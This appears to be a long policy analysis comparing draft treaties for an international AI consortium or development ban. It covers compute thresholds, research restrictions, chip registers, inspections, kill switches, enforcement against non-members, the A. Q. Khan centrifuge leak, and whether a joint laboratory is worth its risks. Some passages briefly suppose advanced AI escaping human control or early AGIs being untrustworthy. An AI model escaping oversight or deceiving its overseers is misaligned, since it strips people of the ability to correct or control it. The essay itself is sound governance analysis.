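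The prohibition also needs a rule about future model releases. Forethought's draft requires a two-thirds majority before the project releases the parameters of its own models, but it doesn't restrict what outsiders release. An outsider could train a model just below the limit of 10²⁷ FLOP and release it to everyone, including states that the members refuse to sell chips to. The limit for releasing a model could be lower than the limit for training one, since a regulator can still withdraw a model that only its developer holds.

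None of the limits in the comparison covers the last technique on the list, using more computing power when a model runs. According to *Beyond Training*, existing legal thresholds don't cover it either. Epoch AI reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents, models that carry out long tasks by themselves, grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Scher and colleagues left out limits on running models because such controls would be more invasive, and because in August 2025 it wasn't obvious that existing models could advance superintelligence just by running. They warn that once a model can do much of AI research itself, governments will have to control its use as well as its training. A consortium that succeeds will own such a model, so its treaty needs rules about who may run it, on how many chips and for what purposes.

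### Whether to forbid research

If better methods keep cutting the compute needed to train a model to a third each year, a model that now takes 10²⁴ FLOP would take 10²² in a little over four years, and 16 unmonitored chips could train it in 18 days. Scher and colleagues conclude that governments must also restrict research into such methods, because otherwise ordinary home computers would eventually become dangerous, and they think monitoring those would be wrong even if it were possible. They also worry about sudden leaps and about kinds of AI that don't depend on large numbers of chips.

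The draft restricts research on better training methods for general-purpose AI, on training spread across many small sites, and on making or designing better AI chips. A technical body would decide which of this research to forbid and which to allow under supervision. Members couldn't fund, host, publish or teach the forbidden research. Research on particular uses, such as diagnosing disease or discovering drugs, would stay unrestricted as long as it didn't make AI more capable in general.

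Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is normally a bad idea. They also concede that a government could abuse its lists of researchers, though they think an uncontrolled race would concentrate power far more. Other objections are practical:

- A few people with ordinary computers could work on a new kind of AI, and nobody might notice.
- The boundary is vague. A team that finds a cheaper way to train a model for reading scans may have found a cheaper way to train any model.
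- In the United States, a ban on publishing might violate the right to free speech. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made some nuclear information secret from the moment anyone thought of it, even a private citizen. A case in 1979 about a magazine article on the hydrogen bomb could have tested that rule, but the government dropped it.

MAGIC's plan to build smaller, better understood models that match existing ones creates a further difficulty. Hausenloy and colleagues note that the same techniques could make the largest models far more capable. A ban would therefore forbid some safety research too. They nevertheless want safety research to continue outside MAGIC, on subjects such as understanding what happens inside a model.

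A consortium that needs its monopoly for two or three years could probably do without a research ban and lower the FLOP limit instead. Over a longer period, that stops working. If a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP were cut threefold each year, it would fall after five years to about 4 × 10²¹, which 16 chips can do in a week. Enforcing the treaty would then mean policing small clusters everywhere or restricting the research that had made them dangerous. Scher and colleagues suggest starting with restrictions on funding and publication, which are milder than a ban. Most researchers want a legal job and a public record of their work, so these restrictions might discourage many of them without making the research itself a crime.

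### Companies, armies and non-members

Treaties bind states, so each member has to promise to stop prohibited development by companies under its jurisdiction as well as by its own agencies. Scher and colleagues say this explicitly, and they also cover work split between countries. If a company in one country hires an engineer in a second to operate chips in a third, for example, each of the three governments must stop the part in its own country.

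Forethought's draft is less carefully worded. Member countries promise only not to train above the limit without approval, and non-members keep their good standing if they have "not themselves tried" to do so. Read literally, these terms mean a government could let a private company train above the limit and remain in good standing. Very large companies may also join as members, but the obligations appear under a heading for member countries. The draft is in plain English and its intention is clear, so these gaps are easy to close, but a government looking for an excuse would use them.

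Hausenloy and colleagues propose that governments order cloud providers, which rent out computing power, to refuse runs above the limit. They argue that providers already track the size of their customers' runs and that almost all AI companies work with one. But some developers own their data centres. SpaceX, for example, trains its own models and owns the world's largest AI data centre, Colossus 2 in Tennessee. So the duty has to fall on whoever operates the chips, even when there is no customer.

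Governments will want to exempt their armed forces and intelligence agencies, as Intelsat's members did, but in an AI consortium this exemption would destroy the monopoly. A member could put its leading company's next run under a defence contract and continue with the same staff, chips and model. Abecassis and colleagues estimate that the United States has about 75% of the world's AI computing capacity, so if it used the exemption freely, the ban would cover only the remaining quarter. Other members couldn't see what was happening inside the exempt programme, so the prudent ones would start their own.

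A member is also a more dangerous competitor than most outsiders. Its scientists have learned the consortium's methods by working there, so its national programme would have little or nothing to catch up on. Even with a hundredfold lead over every non-member, the consortium could be unable to pause because one of its own members was close behind. The members would then be racing each other again while still funding a joint laboratory.

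Scher and colleagues offer a better compromise. They apply the same training limits to military data centres, but check them with more automatic monitoring and less access for foreign inspectors. They admit that other members might think this unfair. Armies could still run existing models and train small ones for particular tasks, which covers much of what they want from AI.

Non-members haven't promised anything, so the treaty has to restrict what members sell them. Hausenloy and colleagues would ban exports of AI chips, their designs and the machines that make them to states that refuse to sign. Scher and colleagues' draft has a similar rule, but it would also require both the United States and China to approve sales of chipmaking machines between members. They worry that a state might join, build factories and then leave. Non-members could still rent chips in member countries, where inspectors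 would monitor them.

The draft treaty requires a departing member to give a year's notice and, during that year, to hand over or disable all its large chip clusters. This goes further than the withdrawal rules found in earlier treaties. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and built a bomb despite sanctions, so a government determined to leave might also keep its chips. The clause would at least make such a refusal an early and public warning. A consortium's version of the clause should also cover the departing member's copies or shares of the model parameters, and the staff it had sent.

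### How centrifuge designs left Urenco

The export rules don't cover what people know. Urenco, a European consortium that enriches uranium, learned how much one employee of a subcontractor could take with him. West Germany, the Netherlands and Britain founded it in 1971 under the Treaty of Almelo to develop gas centrifuges, fast-spinning machines that can enrich uranium for power stations or bombs. *Would Urenco's Sale Pose a Proliferation Risk?* (Hibbs and Rengifo, 2013) explains that the three governments were responsible for protecting the technology and supervised the company through a joint committee that decided by consensus.

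In May 1972 Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist who had studied in Europe, joined FDO, a Dutch engineering firm that subcontracted for Urenco's Dutch partner. He never worked for Urenco itself, but *A. Q. Khan Nuclear Chronology* (Laufer 2005) records that Khan visited the enrichment plant at Almelo within a week. He had no clearance, but his employers agreed to the visit and to many later ones. In September 1974, four months after India's first nuclear test, he wrote to Pakistan's prime minister and offered his help. Late that year the Dutch partner asked him to translate the designs of two advanced German centrifuges, the G-1 and G-2, and he had the designs to himself for 16 days.

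Dutch intelligence suspected A. Q. Khan almost from the start because he asked about technical matters unrelated to his work. In October 1975 his employer, FDO, moved him to other duties. On 15 December he left for Pakistan with copied blueprints and the contact details of nearly 100 suppliers. Pakistan had already begun buying parts from some of Urenco's suppliers that August. In April 1978, less than two and a half years after he left, his laboratory enriched uranium for the first time, in a centrifuge adapted from the G-1.

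American intelligence officials twice persuaded the Dutch not to arrest A. Q. Khan so that they could keep watching him. A Dutch court convicted him in his absence in 1983, but an appeals court overturned the verdict two years later because he hadn't received a proper summons. By then Pakistan was close to having enough enriched uranium for a bomb. Khan went on to sell centrifuge technology to Iran and Libya, and probably to North Korea. Inspectors in Libya saw equipment that diplomats described as clearly based on the designs of Urenco's Dutch and German branches, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Dutch Confirm Possible Spread of Arms Secrets*.

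The other members learned of the breach late. In January 1980 a British MP asked Margaret Thatcher why the Dutch had waited four years to tell her government. She replied that a Dutch report was examining how far officials had understood what Khan was doing, and that she couldn't discuss it (Hansard, 1980). According to the website Kernenergie in Nederland, investigators said in the published version that they couldn't prove beyond doubt that he had deliberately taken secrets, but concluded in a passage the government kept from parliament that he had been able to collect everything FDO knew about centrifuges. A radio programme revealed that passage in 2005.

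Urenco's governments later tightened the rules. Under a 2005 treaty, a separate company holds the centrifuge designs, and the plants are "black boxes" whose operators can't see the technology inside. Hibbs and Rengifo consider the protection relatively robust, although a few regulators and builders still receive some secret information. An AI consortium could similarly let members use its models without seeing the parameters. But Khan worked for a company that helped develop the centrifuges, and a black box doesn't hide technology from the people who build it. Forethought's project would face a similar risk from the companies it hired to do the development.

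Hausenloy and colleagues propose much stricter rules for MAGIC. Its computers would have no connection to the internet. Scientists would undergo background checks and have their private lives monitored, and each would see only part of the work. They would sign secrecy agreements and would face prison for breaking them. They would also promise not to join similar AI projects after they left. MAGIC would vet its research before sharing it, even with researchers from member states.

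Dividing up the work would have helped most against Khan, who got the German designs through a translation job outside his field. A promise not to join a competitor would not have stopped him, because he went to a country that wanted him to break it. Such a promise might also fail in California, where many AI researchers live, because the state generally refuses to enforce these contracts. Members would have to write the restriction into their own criminal law and agree to extradite people who broke it. They could also pay departing staff to do other work. Scher and colleagues cite as a model an international centre that paid former Soviet weapons scientists to do peaceful research in the 1990s.

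Hausenloy and colleagues take encouragement from the Manhattan Project, which they say stayed secret although it employed about 130,000 people. The project did stay secret from the public, but Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the bomb in 1945. Secrecy can delay a hold-out, and Pakistan still needed years and many foreign parts. An AI hold-out that learns a better training method still needs chips, but it may already have them.

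### Signs of a clause that will not hold

A drafter should be suspicious of a clause if:

- it forbids "AGI" or "unsafe" models, so that somebody has to prove what the developer intended or what the model would have done
- it gives a limit in FLOP without a rule for 8-bit arithmetic, repeated runs or the attempts in reinforcement learning
- the limit stays where it is whenever the members disagree
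- it covers new models and leaves people free to keep training old ones
- members promise not to train, but don't promise to stop their companies
- it relies on a landlord to refuse a tenant, and some developers own the building
- it contains the words "except for national security"
- the members who would benefit from an exemption have enough votes to grant it
- a member can leave with its chips and its copy of the model
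- the secrecy rules cover the consortium's employees but not its contractors, translators and suppliers
- a government that discovers a leak may investigate for years before it tells the others

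## Assigning the powers to detect, stop and punish violations

People who propose a consortium have usually thought more about what outsiders should be forbidden to do than about who will stop them. Even a verifiable ban needs inspectors to check compliance and a government willing to act on their findings. The hardest violator to deal with is a state that never joined the treaty, because it hasn't agreed to the ban and doesn't let inspectors in.

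### The powers in order of use

Enforcement starts with a record of who has the chips and where. Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, each member has 120 days to list every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents, with its location, the type and number of chips and, where possible, their serial numbers. Members must then update the list at least every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any chips. Belfield would start with the sellers and the biggest buyers, and thinks a basic register needs reports from only six companies: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta.

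Somebody then has to check the entries. Suppose a register lists 5 million chips, and 100,000 of them (2%) have gone to an undeclared data centre. Auditors who check 150 entries at random have about a 95% chance of discovering that chips are missing (1 − 0.98¹⁵⁰), though they still won't know where the chips are. Chips that answer a timed signal could help locate them. Belfield writes that a chip that was supposed to be in Europe but is in China would reply a few microseconds late. The delay should be far longer, and so easier to detect, because a signal in optical fibre takes about 40 milliseconds to travel 8,000 kilometres.

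Inspectors find out what the declared chips are doing. Scher and colleagues would let them stay on site, install cameras, and measure power, heat and network traffic. Operators would declare their computations, and inspectors could rerun some to check whether the results matched. The American nuclear regulator already keeps two resident inspectors at every commercial nuclear power station, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) monitors nuclear sites with more than 1,400 cameras. But inspectors need the host government's consent, which can take a long time to get. According to Belfield, the IAEA had existed for thirteen years before its members agreed on model rules for inspections.

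If inspectors find a forbidden run, somebody has to order the operator to halt it. Under Scher and colleagues' draft, a government that discovers such a run must stop it and report it to the treaty's technical body, and only that body can let it resume. The technical body can also pause a lawful run if the model shows worrying abilities. Pauses are fairly cheap, because developers save copies of a model during training and can continue from the latest one. If an idle H100 costs its owner $2 an hour, stopping 100,000 of them for a week by mistake costs about $34 million. The treaty should specify who pays for such mistakes, or inspectors may hesitate to give the order. It should also specify who enforces the order, since a halt works only if the host government will use its police or courts against the operator, which may be one of its own agencies.

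When that government refuses, others can stop selling it chips. This has a good chance of working, because only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines, and two or three companies dominate the special memory that AI chips need. Belfield adds that chips are hard to stockpile, since new generations make old ones uncompetitive within years or even months. An embargo therefore hinders a country's next training run much more than its current one. Switching chips off remotely, as Belfield's plan for chips that need regular approval would allow, would be quicker. But Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that mechanisms strong enough to resist a competent state would take two to five years to develop. They hope governments could then add them to existing chips within one or two years, provided the governments knew where the chips were.

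Trade sanctions depend on the cooperation of the violator's main trading partners, and governments are slow to agree on them. The UN Security Council imposed its first sanctions on Iran in December 2006, more than four years after the Natanz plant became public knowledge. Five 290-day training runs could have finished in that time, one after another. Members could save time by agreeing on the penalties in advance, as Baruch wanted in 1946.

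The last resort is to disable the data centre by sabotage or armed attack. Scher and colleagues accept that countries might have to do this. They want members to gather their chips in a few declared places partly so that others can disable them if necessary, and they expect little damage to the surroundings. Retaliation is a greater danger, and few governments would risk it from a state with nuclear weapons. The UN Charter allows force only in self-defence or with the Security Council's authority, and members of a treaty can't sign away the rights of a state outside it. When Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, the Council condemned the attack unanimously, and Iraq then built a larger, secret weapons programme.

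### A forbidden run in a non-member state

Suppose a state outside the treaty owns 100,000 H100s and starts a run of slightly more than 10²⁷ FLOP, which will take about 290 days at the efficiency assumed earlier. Other governments would probably know about the data centre. By Belfield's figures, Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,000 H100s in a 27-megawatt data centre, so 100,000 would need roughly 170 megawatts. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies can probably find sites a tenth as large. Governments would find it harder to tell that the chips were training a model.

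| Design | Who would notice | Who may act | By what means | Where the text is silent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAGIC (Hausenloy and colleagues) | Nobody in particular, though a chip directory might show the purchases | Governments that have signed | Export bans on chips, designs and chipmaking machines | How to stop the run |
| Belfield | Auditors of the chip register, if the chips had been diverted | Governments in his Secure Chips Agreement | No more advanced chips, and remote switch-off if the chips allow it | What to do if the existing chips keep working |
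| Forethought | Nobody named | Members with two thirds of the votes | Loss of profits, access to models and all AI trade | Who verifies, and what to do if exclusion fails |
| MIRI (Scher and colleagues) | Intelligence agencies, chiefly American and Chinese | The coalition, led by the United States and China | Chip embargo, sanctions, then disruption | The main text has no test for moving from sanctions to disruption |

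The designs also differ in how early the run would count as a violation. The run passes MAGIC's suggested limit of 10²⁴ FLOP after seven hours. Under MIRI's draft, the state is already a concern before it switches on its chips, because only members may own or operate chips that could lead to superintelligence without supervision. The state never agreed to that rule, but the coalition would still have grounds to act early.

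Forethought's limit is 10²⁷ FLOP, which the run passes only on its last day. Members wouldn't have to wait until then, because its draft treaty also withdraws benefits from a state that has "tried" to exceed the limit. But a month into the run, the state would have used only 10²⁶ FLOP and could say that it planned to stop at half the limit. Members would then have to prove what the state intended, which a limit in FLOP was supposed to make unnecessary. The draft puts some of the burden of proof on the state, which must have "verifiably" not tried. If members read the word that way and somebody had the job of verifying, a government that refused inspectors would lose its benefits without anyone having to prove a violation.

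Belfield was writing about regulated development by several companies, and his plan has no ban at 10²⁷ FLOP. Under his plan, the state in this example would be a "compute haven", and members would withhold chips until it accepted the rules. The prospect of getting chips again might persuade a state that wanted AI mainly for its economy, but a government that believed this one run would give it a decisive military advantage would probably finish the run first.

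Unless the chips already have a remote switch, only MIRI's plan includes a way to stop the run within 290 days against the state's will, because it allows disruption, which carries a risk of war. Scher and colleagues concede that a country that already has chips could break out quickly. They say that if governments dismantled the existing chips and chip factories, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild them, giving others far more time to use milder measures. They chose not to propose this because people would lose the benefits of today's AI.

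### Whether the developer should police its own monopoly

Unlike a licensing authority, a consortium has its own models to sell, so it could profit from refusing competitors permission to train. In Forethought's design, the project trains the most advanced models, decides which members may also train above the limit, oversees their runs, judges whether non-members are in good standing and enforces the rules. Members share its profits in proportion to their investment. Suppose a British company applies to train a model that would cut the project's profits by $10 billion a year. The United States, with 52% of the shares, would lose up to $5.2 billion a year by agreeing. It might be more willing to judge the model safe if the applicant were American.

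The applicant would also have to show the project's overseers how it intended to train the model, and so give its plans to its strongest competitor. The companies hired to develop the project's AI would benefit most from a refusal, and their engineers would be the obvious people to ask for a technical opinion. If the project's own model behaved dangerously, the people responsible for reporting it would also work for the project, which would have to explain the behaviour.

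The United States tried a similar arrangement. From 1954 its Atomic Energy Commission both promoted civilian nuclear power and regulated its safety. Critics complained that the first job was corrupting the second, and in 1974 Congress abolished the commission and gave safety regulation to a separate agency.

Belfield proposes a separate International AI Agency, modelled on the IAEA, that would set standards, monitor companies and eventually inspect data centres. It could also oversee the joint partnership, the transfer of the partnership's models to member states and the organisations that receive them. He contrasts this with an earlier proposal by Robert Trager and colleagues for a body that would certify governments, much as the International Civil Aviation Organization checks how well states regulate their airlines. This body would need fewer staff and could find out that a member had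 no working law against outside development, but it would be less likely to find a secret data centre in a country with excellent laws.

Two features of Belfield's agency would have to change before it could police a monopoly. He wants it to promote frontier AI as well as make it safe, and says it wouldn't seek to prevent frontier development. A monopoly is meant to prevent most of that development. He also thinks the agency would probably consist of American allies without China, and he expects the American government to make the decisions in the partnership. The same governments would then control both the developer and its inspectors. The agency's independence would depend more on who can dismiss its head and cut its budget than on whether it is formally separate.

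The Acheson–Lilienthal board argued in 1946 for keeping expertise and policing together, and the argument is stronger for AI because training methods change every few months. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do the research they want to restrict, and a consortium would hire many of the best. Its engineers would be the first to learn that a new method had made the current FLOP limit too high. An outside agency might hear about the method a year later, and would be one more organisation from which a spy could steal it.

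But inspectors can get this expertise without letting the consortium make the decisions. The treaty could oblige the consortium to tell the agency about any method that affected the limits, and to lend it engineers for a few years at a time. The agency would decide whether to open a case, order a halt or recommend a penalty, and would inspect the consortium under the same rules as everyone else. Borrowed engineers would not be allowed to work on applications from companies that competed with the consortium. This arrangement would be slower than a single organisation and would lead to constant disputes about secrets, but it seems clearly better than letting the consortium judge its rivals. Even Hausenloy and colleagues, who want the strictest monopoly, make member governments responsible for checking one another and mention a monitoring agency alongside MAGIC.

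### Votes, vetoes and defaults

MIRI's draft has an Executive Council that initially consists of the United States and China. It decides by consensus, and each member can veto the technical body's actions. The effect of a veto depends on what happens by default when members disagree. A training run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP needs written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors, so it doesn't start if either refuses. If the members disagree about a penalty, however, the violator goes unpunished.

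The consensus rule could be a serious problem for challenge inspections, which are short-notice visits to a suspected site. The council has to approve these inspections, so if the rule applies to them, either superpower could block an inspection of its own territory. Scher and colleagues take the idea from the Chemical Weapons Convention, under which an inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the executive council vote to stop it. Drafters who adopt the convention's inspections should adopt its voting rule too, and exclude the suspect from the vote if there are only two members.

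Remote switch-off has a similar weakness. The draft suggests ways for the council to disable chips when it can't verify what they are doing, but under the consensus rule either superpower could veto disabling its own chips. The treaty could instead use the renewable permission that Belfield describes, so that chips in both countries would stop unless both governments renewed the permission every month. Neither government could then keep its chips running by blocking a decision, but each could threaten to shut down chips that the other's hospitals and banks use during an unrelated dispute, such as one over steel tariffs. It would be safer if an expired permission only prevented large training runs and left the chips able to run existing models, but the chips would need a reliable way to distinguish the two.

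Forethought's draft treats enforcement as a major decision that needs two thirds of the votes. If every share carried a vote, the United States would have 52% and all the other countries together 48%, so the others could never punish it. The United States and the other eight founders would have 67% between them, just above the 66.7% needed to punish another country. If one founder with an average share of 1.9% objected, the rest would need support from non-founders. That requirement protects weaker states from a hasty accusation, but gathering the support could use up much of the 290 days.

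Belfield considers several voting systems for his partnership, including unanimity, one vote for each state, and extra votes for states that pay more. He thinks any of them could lead to deadlock or to the United States being outvoted, so he expects the United States to make the decisions. An ally that disagreed could complain or leave.

Some decisions can't wait for a vote. MIRI's draft has a thirty-day rule for emergency changes to the FLOP limit. The same rule would suit halt orders and chip embargoes, which governments can reverse if they turn out to be mistakes, but not an attack on a data centre, which they can't undo.

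### Defection by the strongest member

The United States would be the most dangerous defector in Forethought's plan, because it would host half the project's chips and most of the likely contractors. Forethought worries that the United States might take full control of the data centres once the project had created AGI. To guard against this, the plan would divide the encrypted parameters among the founders and give them kill switches for the data centres. Two thirds of the nine founders would have to agree before anyone could decrypt the parameters, so the United States would need five others to agree.

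Neither safeguard appears in Forethought's draft treaty, so a drafter who copied the treaty text would leave out the main protection against the host.

The summary also doesn't specify whether one leader could use the switch alone. Suppose each of the nine founders has a 2% chance in any year of pressing it wrongly, because of a false alarm, a hacker or a domestic crisis. The chance of at least one wrong shutdown is:

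1 − 0.98⁹ ≈ 17% a year

If two founders have to press it, the chance of a mistaken press falls to about 1.3%, assuming they make mistakes independently. But New Zealand's prime minister would then have to find a second leader who was awake, convinced and willing to offend the United States. Requiring two founders still seems better than requiring one, but any rule that required the host's agreement would be useless.

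A kill switch can stop the project's chips, but the engineers would still live in California and know how they had trained the model. The switches would cover only the project's chips, so the United States could use its other chips and the best methods to train a replacement while the other founders were still objecting. Dividing the parameters stops helping once the founders have allowed the American data centres to run the model, because a working copy is then on American soil. Forethought also proposes the division only if it is technically feasible.

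The other founders would need a way to punish the host as well as delay it. Forethought lists threats they could make to get the United States to join, and they could make the same threats if the United States defected. They could stop supplying chipmaking equipment, close their markets to American AI, forbid their citizens to work on it, or sell to China. The Netherlands, Japan and South Korea have real power over the chip supply. However, Belfield points out that the East Asian allies depend on the United States to defend them against China, and he doubts that Britain or France could take over that role. An equipment embargo would also take months or years to matter, and the United States would already have the model.

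MIRI gives this job to another superpower. China could watch American data centres with its own inspectors and satellites, and it has no American protection to lose by complaining. The United States could do the same in China. This is a more credible check than any available to the eight smaller founders in Forethought's plan. But the two governments might agree to relax the rules for themselves. They alone appoint and can recall the head of the technical body, and they alone pay the regular budget. Other members may join the council's discussions if invited, but they can't vote unless the council admits them to it.

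A consortium that relies on the United States and its allies has no good way to punish its host. It can make defection slower and more visible, mainly by keeping much of the computing power abroad and preventing the host from secretly gaining a head start. A consortium that includes China as an equal has a better chance of deterring both countries, but it has to give Chinese inspectors access, which Belfield thinks Western governments would fear could be used for espionage.

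### What governments can already do

A drafter in late 2026 can build on existing powers, but these mostly apply to companies that sell goods or services. The strongest are American export controls on chips. The United States began restricting exports of advanced AI chips in October 2022, chiefly to slow China, and other countries in the supply chain joined later. It also claims authority over many chips made in foreign factories that use American technology. In May 2025 the Commerce Department warned that suppliers might need a licence even to provide computing power for training a model, if they knew the model was for Chinese military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. This comes close to a ban on some training runs abroad, but it binds the supplier, so a state that trains a model on its own chips doesn't need American permission.

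American governments can also change their minds about these powers. Belfield wrote in 2024 that the chip controls had enough support in both parties to continue for the foreseeable future. They did continue, but in December 2025 President Trump said he would let Nvidia sell its H200, a more powerful successor to the H100, to approved customers in China in return for 25% of the proceeds. Belfield had also wanted to build on the American reporting rules for large training runs, but Trump had already revoked the executive order behind them. A treaty would have to turn such controls into obligations that no member could waive on its own.

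The European Commission's powers apply later, when a developer wants to sell a model. Since August 2026 it has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand information, evaluate a model and require the developer to restrict it, withdraw it from the European market or recall it. It can also fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These rules apply to foreign companies too, and few would want to lose the European market. But the Act doesn't cover research and development before a model is released, so the Commission can't use it to forbid a training run. Nor can the Commission withdraw a model that a foreign government keeps for its own use, because that model was never on the European market.

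In the White House accord of September 2026, leading American companies promised to police themselves, according to the Associated Press report *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary, so a company that ignored it would not be breaking the law. It also places no duty on developers in other countries.

The dialogue between the United States and China, described in Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026), brings together the two governments that MIRI's plan needs most. They could use it to negotiate limits or warn each other about an accident. But the dialogue gives neither government authority over the other's data centres, let alone those of a third country.

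The UN Security Council could order a state to stop a training run if it decided that the run threatened international peace. In July 2006 it issued a similar order, requiring Iran to suspend uranium enrichment, but Iran refused. Any of the Council's five permanent members, which include the United States and China, can veto such an order.

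## Judging whether the joint project is worth adding to the ban

If governments can enforce a worldwide ban on outside development, the ban ends the race between developers with or without a joint laboratory. The consortium then needs some other strong justification, because it would continue the most dangerous work after that work had been banned everywhere else.

### Halting, inspecting or building

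MIRI would start with the halt. Scher and colleagues treat a joint project as a rival plan and reject it because nobody yet knows how to align a superintelligence (make it pursue what people want), and an international body wouldn't know either. A joint project appears only at the end of their own plan, as one possible condition for lifting the halt. Other conditions are a record of solving alignment problems over several years, agreement among experts that the methods work, and strong controls on misuse. Governments might add conditions about unemployment or the concentration of power. MIRI's *Summary* (2026), published in May, still gives catastrophe as the most likely result if anyone builds superhuman AI with present methods.

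Some campaigners for "red lines", or limits that no developer may cross, would agree on those limits first and then set up an inspection agency like the IAEA. They think disaster could be only months or a few years away, and that the world lacks enforcement and political will more than it lacks research. If so, a new laboratory would spend the available time hiring staff and putting up buildings. They also expect that any laboratory governments did fund would try to catch up with the leading developers, which would do little for safety. Their precedent is the protection of the ozone layer. Governments signed a general convention in 1985, agreed on specific limits in the Montreal Protocol in 1987, and later tightened them.

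These campaigners would welcome a project that came with a credible pause and included OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, but they don't believe the heads of those companies would agree to it. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, might agree. At Davos in January 2026, an interviewer asked whether he would advocate a pause if all the other big AI companies were willing, and he replied "I think so", according to the blog post *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026). He added that he had always hoped developers would collaborate scientifically as AGI came close. But his answer was conditional on everyone else stopping, and a ban is the most likely way to achieve that.

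Brundage argued in *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an “IAEA for AI”* that such an agency would not be enough to prevent international crises over AI. He wrote this in June 2025, the month Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites that the IAEA had been inspecting for years. His argument is a fair warning against relying on inspectors alone, though it is hard to see how a joint laboratory would have helped in that case.

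Forethought tentatively favours a joint project, but it compares the project with an American government project, regulated private companies, and a project led by the United Nations, not with a ban alone. It expects most of the gains to come from a monopoly, which gives the developer time to slow down, and from making it harder for the leading country to become a dictatorship. A ban that holds would provide that time without a project, and would stop any country from using a superintelligence to rule the others, because none would exist. So Forethought's main reasons apply only if somebody is going to build AGI fairly soon regardless of the treaty. Much of the disagreement with MIRI is therefore about how long a ban can last.

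### Rewards, jobs and a way to continue

A joint project could reward countries for obeying the ban by sharing its discoveries with every member, since giving a discovery to one more country costs almost nothing. Hausenloy and colleagues expect MAGIC's first results to be scientific breakthroughs like AlphaFold, a DeepMind program that predicts the shapes of proteins. But AlphaFold is the kind of specialised AI that the ban would leave legal, so a drug company or a university could make the next one.

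In a post about countries that stay outside the treaty, MIRI suggests rewards for members that don't require a joint developer. Members would get access to supervised chips for socially useful work, and rich members would pay much of the cost of monitoring for poor ones. Members would also refuse to import AI services from non-members, so that careless foreign companies couldn't undercut domestic ones.

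The only reward a project adds is therefore access to more capable general models, which the ban exists to withhold until they are safe. In the early years, the project could only promise them. If it stopped for five years because it couldn't prove its next design safe, it would be doing its job, but it would have nothing new to give its members, and some governments would question what they were paying for. The need to keep members happy might give the project a new reason to hurry.

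Jobs for researchers are a somewhat better argument for the joint project. MIRI worries that even a few people who can advance frontier AI could make a large difference to a country outside the treaty. It wants the coalition to pay former AI developers to do safer research, which would also make them more expensive for such a country to hire. This wouldn't cost much by industry standards. Paying 10,000 researchers $500,000 each would cost $5 billion a year, less than the cost Abecassis and colleagues projected for the leading training run in 2028.

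Money won't satisfy researchers who want to build the most advanced models in the world, though, and only a consortium could let them do that legally. But they would also learn its newest methods. After five years, a researcher who had worked at the frontier would have much more to offer a hold-out than one who had studied the safety of small models.

The best reason for a project is that the halt may end one day. If governments simply lifted it, the companies would start racing again, with the same chips and perhaps better methods. This is presumably why Scher and colleagues include a monitored project among their conditions. However, their plan needs the project only at the end of the halt. In the meantime, governments could write its charter, choose its sites and settle who controls its models, all without training anything. They shouldn't leave this until the last moment, since CERN took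 more than six years to get from a signed convention to its first large accelerator.

The joint project might also be useful if the ban began to fail. Scher and colleagues admit that leaders may one day have to choose between the risk that a secret project builds superintelligence and the risk of abandoning the agreement and building it themselves. If they chose to build, a secure laboratory under shared control would be better than several national programmes started in a panic. But leaders who already had a finished laboratory might give up on the ban sooner.

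Whether a project has to train new models during the halt depends on how safety research makes progress. Some AI companies want AI systems to do much of this research. That was the goal of a since-disbanded team at OpenAI, and it is a key focus of a team at Anthropic. Scher and colleagues answer that the first AGIs may not be able to solve the alignment of superintelligence quickly, while more capable ones that could solve it would be more dangerous to create. The early systems might also be untrustworthy, and people would still have to get useful work out of them. This seems like a good reason for caution, but it doesn't show that researchers can solve alignment with the models of 2026. If they can't, a ban alone would never meet the conditions for lifting it, and somebody would have to build more capable models under supervision.

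### What the project would cost

As a laboratory improves its methods, a leak can do more damage. Suppose the consortium cuts the computing power needed for a given ability to a third each year, the historical rate, and the ban stops similar research elsewhere. After five years, its methods are 243 times more efficient. If they leak, an outsider who stays within a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP can train a model that would once have needed 2.4 × 10²⁶, about half of what xAI used for Grok-3. A thousand H100s could do this in a month. Outsiders would probably make some progress of their own, so the leak would improve their efficiency by less than 243 times. Still, a ban alone would not create a central store of new methods to steal.

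Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) says it is unclear whether merging Western projects into one would improve security. One project has fewer systems to defend and can get the best protection a government offers. But it is a more attractive target, and adversaries may start spying on it before its defences are ready. It may even be easier to infiltrate if it employs more people in more buildings than the separate projects would have.

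Hausenloy and colleagues admit that many research groups would make faster progress on safety than one, which also counts against a joint project. Competing companies have some incentive to find faults in each other's models and to publish safety research that makes them look responsible. A consortium without rivals would lack that incentive. A halt would also end competition at the frontier, but it would leave universities and companies free to study existing models in their own ways, while a consortium would try to hire their best researchers. Having fewer groups does have an advantage, because each additional group that trains frontier models might build a disastrous one. But that is a reason to prefer no project to one, as well as one project to five.

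Forethought also worries that bureaucracy could cause a multinational project to fall behind its competitors or to make an incompetent decision that lets AI escape human control. Slowness would be acceptable under a ban, but incompetence would be a more serious problem because nobody else would be allowed to do the work better.

The ban also becomes harder to defend once the countries running the joint project are exempt from it. MIRI's draft gives the United States and China far more power than other members, but its limit on training applies to them too. With a consortium, a hold-out has to promise not to build something that other countries are building. The Non-Proliferation Treaty has a similar defect, because it recognises five nuclear powers and forbids nuclear weapons to its other members. India has never joined and calls the arrangement discriminatory. A government could accept that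 nobody should have superintelligence and still refuse to leave it to a laboratory in which it has no vote. That refusal looks quite reasonable if the laboratory also judges applications from its own rivals.

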